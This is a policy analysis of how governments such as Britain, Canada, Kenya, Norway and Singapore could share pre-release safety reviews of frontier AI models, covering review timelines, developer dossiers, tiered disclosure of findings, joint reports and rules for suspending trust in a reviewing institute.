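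According to LBC's paraphrase, Trump would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis, likewise describes the American administration as resisting international regulation. A reasonable argument for this position is that much of the harm would fall on the United States if global rules delayed its developers, yet it would be only one of the many governments writing them. Rules that many governments must approve also change slowly, whereas a sensible token limit for tests in 2025 was out of date within a year. However, people in every other country bear some of the risk from American models and cannot vote in American elections.

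The United States objects to restraints on development, but that objection need not extend to shared testing. CAISI takes part in the Network and assessed Kimi K3 with AISI. The US government could therefore accept common methods, an exchange of results and early warnings while refusing to let other countries delay an American release. It may accept Burnham's aim of global standards if they cover how to test models, but is much less likely to do so if they restrict which models a company may build.

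Britain seems to expect a slow start. According to enikos.gr, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks. One person familiar with the discussions spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could go ahead without the United States and China, but it would have access to American models only if developers cooperated voluntarily and Washington didn't object.

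Japan may be more willing to share tests than to endorse rules. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to oversight, but offered to draw on the Japanese institute's knowledge and cooperate on risk assessment and information. Countries with that view could join an arrangement that covers only reviews.

### One model, six weeks before release

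A formal arrangement might combine several of these ideas. Suppose an American developer plans to release a closed model in six weeks, and Britain, Canada, Kenya, Norway and Singapore have agreed to share one review. The United States has not joined but accepts the arrangement as long as its own testers go first.

The five states choose AISI as lead reviewer. American testers have the model for the first ten days. AISI then has four weeks, enough for its quick automated tests and some work by specialists, which leaves four days for comments and a final report. AISI has the staff for this, and British ministers say it has kept its early access. But it has no written promise about when its turn starts, so if the American tests took five weeks, AISI would have only one week left. Only the US government and the developer can give that promise. The US government might see some benefit in it, since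 AISI may find a flaw that threatens American systems too.

The lead also needs a rule for deciding which models are new enough to need a full review. If five developers each released six versions a year, AISI would have thirty reviews to do. At four weeks each, two or three would be under way at any time. If only one version in three needed a full review and the others got a short repeat of the most important tests, AISI would average fewer than one full review at a time. There is no agreed rule for telling the two groups apart, and developers would have an incentive to describe large changes as small.

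On the first day, the developer sends the same **dossier** to all five governments. It identifies the exact version of the model, describes its safeguards and tools, and contains the developer's own test results, including the failures. It also discloses whether any government has objected to the model, as companies must do when they ask Britain's drug regulator to rely on a foreign approval. Parts of the dossier already exist, because several laws require summaries of risk assessments and the Network's guide lists the settings testers should record. But developers have no common format and have not given general consent for governments to share the contents. They might agree if it meant answering one set of questions instead of five.

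### What the other states may see

Canada and Singapore could each send an observer to Britain's AISI. The observers would watch how the testers handle faults and doubtful results, but wouldn't repeat the tests. Foreign experts do the same when a country wants to start issuing IT security certificates. The observers could then tell their own governments how much weight the findings deserve. Britain has agreed to explore staff exchanges with Canada, but no known agreement lets a foreign observer follow a confidential review. The developer would have to consent, and the observers would need security clearance. An American export order like the one of June 2026 would also exclude them.

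Most officials in the five states need much less detail than an observer. The table shows how the arrangement could divide the findings.

| Who may see the finding | Example | When more people may see it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and the developer | A jailbreak that still works | After the developer fixes it |
| Cleared officials | A new way into a power grid's control system | After operators have repaired the flaw |
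| Named officials in all five states | A warning that the model can attack better-defended networks | On the day of release |
| Anyone | Success rates, number of attempts and limits of the test | Immediately after publication |

Some findings, such as working instructions for a weapon, should never be shared outside the most restricted group. Britain has possible channels for sending secret warnings to Canada and Norway, but no known channel to Kenya or Singapore. It would have to set one up with each of those two countries or give them only a general warning, which might be all their banks and hospitals could use.

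AISI has an incentive to classify too much, because a leak would damage its relations with the developer, while few people would notice an unnecessary secret. The arrangement could require AISI to tell every partner when it has a serious finding, and in which field, even if it can't share the details. A partner such as Kenya could then take silence about biological weapons to mean that AISI had found no serious problem there, provided AISI also listed what it had not tested.

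Kenya can contribute without receiving the model. Its institute writes 300 requests for scams in Kiswahili, AISI runs them on the unreleased version, and native speakers in Kenya grade the answers. The Network divided the work in a similar way when Singapore ran multilingual tests and other members graded the results. Doing this before release would be new, and the developer could still strengthen the safeguards. Kenya should repeat some of the requests on the public version, because the developer may have changed the model before releasing it.

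### A shared report and five decisions

AISI drafts one report with contributions from Kenya and the observers. The British and American institutes showed in 2024 that two governments can publish their results side by side, and the format promised in Paris could provide a template. The report should give success rates at several computing budgets and record where the reviewers disagree. If Singapore's observer thinks a test environment was faulty, the report should include that opinion beside the score. It should not include an overall verdict that the model is safe, since the five states may tolerate different risks.

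Each government then decides how to respond. Norway allows its ministries to use the model for routine work. Canada warns its power companies, and Kenya advises phone companies to watch for a particular kind of fraud. None of this prevents the developer from releasing the model on schedule, so the US government has less to object to. But it also means the five states could discover a serious danger and be unable to stop the release.

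Most states already have agencies that can give such advice or set purchasing rules, but many have not decided which agency should read the report and be responsible for the response. That agency should be ready before release day. The EU could use the same report as evidence in its supervision, but the AI Office would have to make its own legal decision.

If the developer brings the release forward, AISI should publish the results it has and list the tests it did not finish. An incomplete report would be more useful than one published a month later, and other governments would see that the developer had not waited for the tests to be finished.

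### When to stop trusting a reviewer

States also need rules for relying less on each other's reviews when something goes wrong. The memorandum between Australia and Canada lets either side leave with six months' notice, which is too slow if a reviewer has withheld a dangerous finding. No known AI agreement has a faster procedure for setting aside one institute's findings.

The arrangement could start by giving each report an expiry date. A report would lapse after three months, or sooner if the developer substantially changed the model, unless AISI confirmed that the findings still held. This would guard against outdated results without implying that the original review was poor.

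Partners should suspend trust in the reviewer itself only for clear reasons agreed in advance, so that they can act without insulting an ally. These reasons could include a failed peer check, a serious finding kept from partners without notice, or political interference with a result. Losing access to a developer's models would also be a reason, but only to suspend trust in reviews of those models. An institute that made a mistake in its cyber tests could still be a good source on biology.

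CAISI's recent history shows why the triggers for suspension need care. Its silence and its staff's reported closeness to the White House are reasons for concern, but neither proves that anybody changed a finding. A partner could reasonably give CAISI's conclusions less weight until it had seen the underlying logs, but suspending acceptance completely would discard evidence that might well be sound. The same rules would have to apply to AISI if ministers seeking a developer's investment delayed an awkward report.

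A small state that stops relying on the lead institute's reviews can halt new purchases of the model at once, much as aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX. Deciding when to rely on them again is harder, because a country such as Norway or Kenya may have nobody who can check a corrected cyber test. The partners would therefore need to name a second institute in advance to check the lead's corrected work, and make sure the second institute has access to the model.
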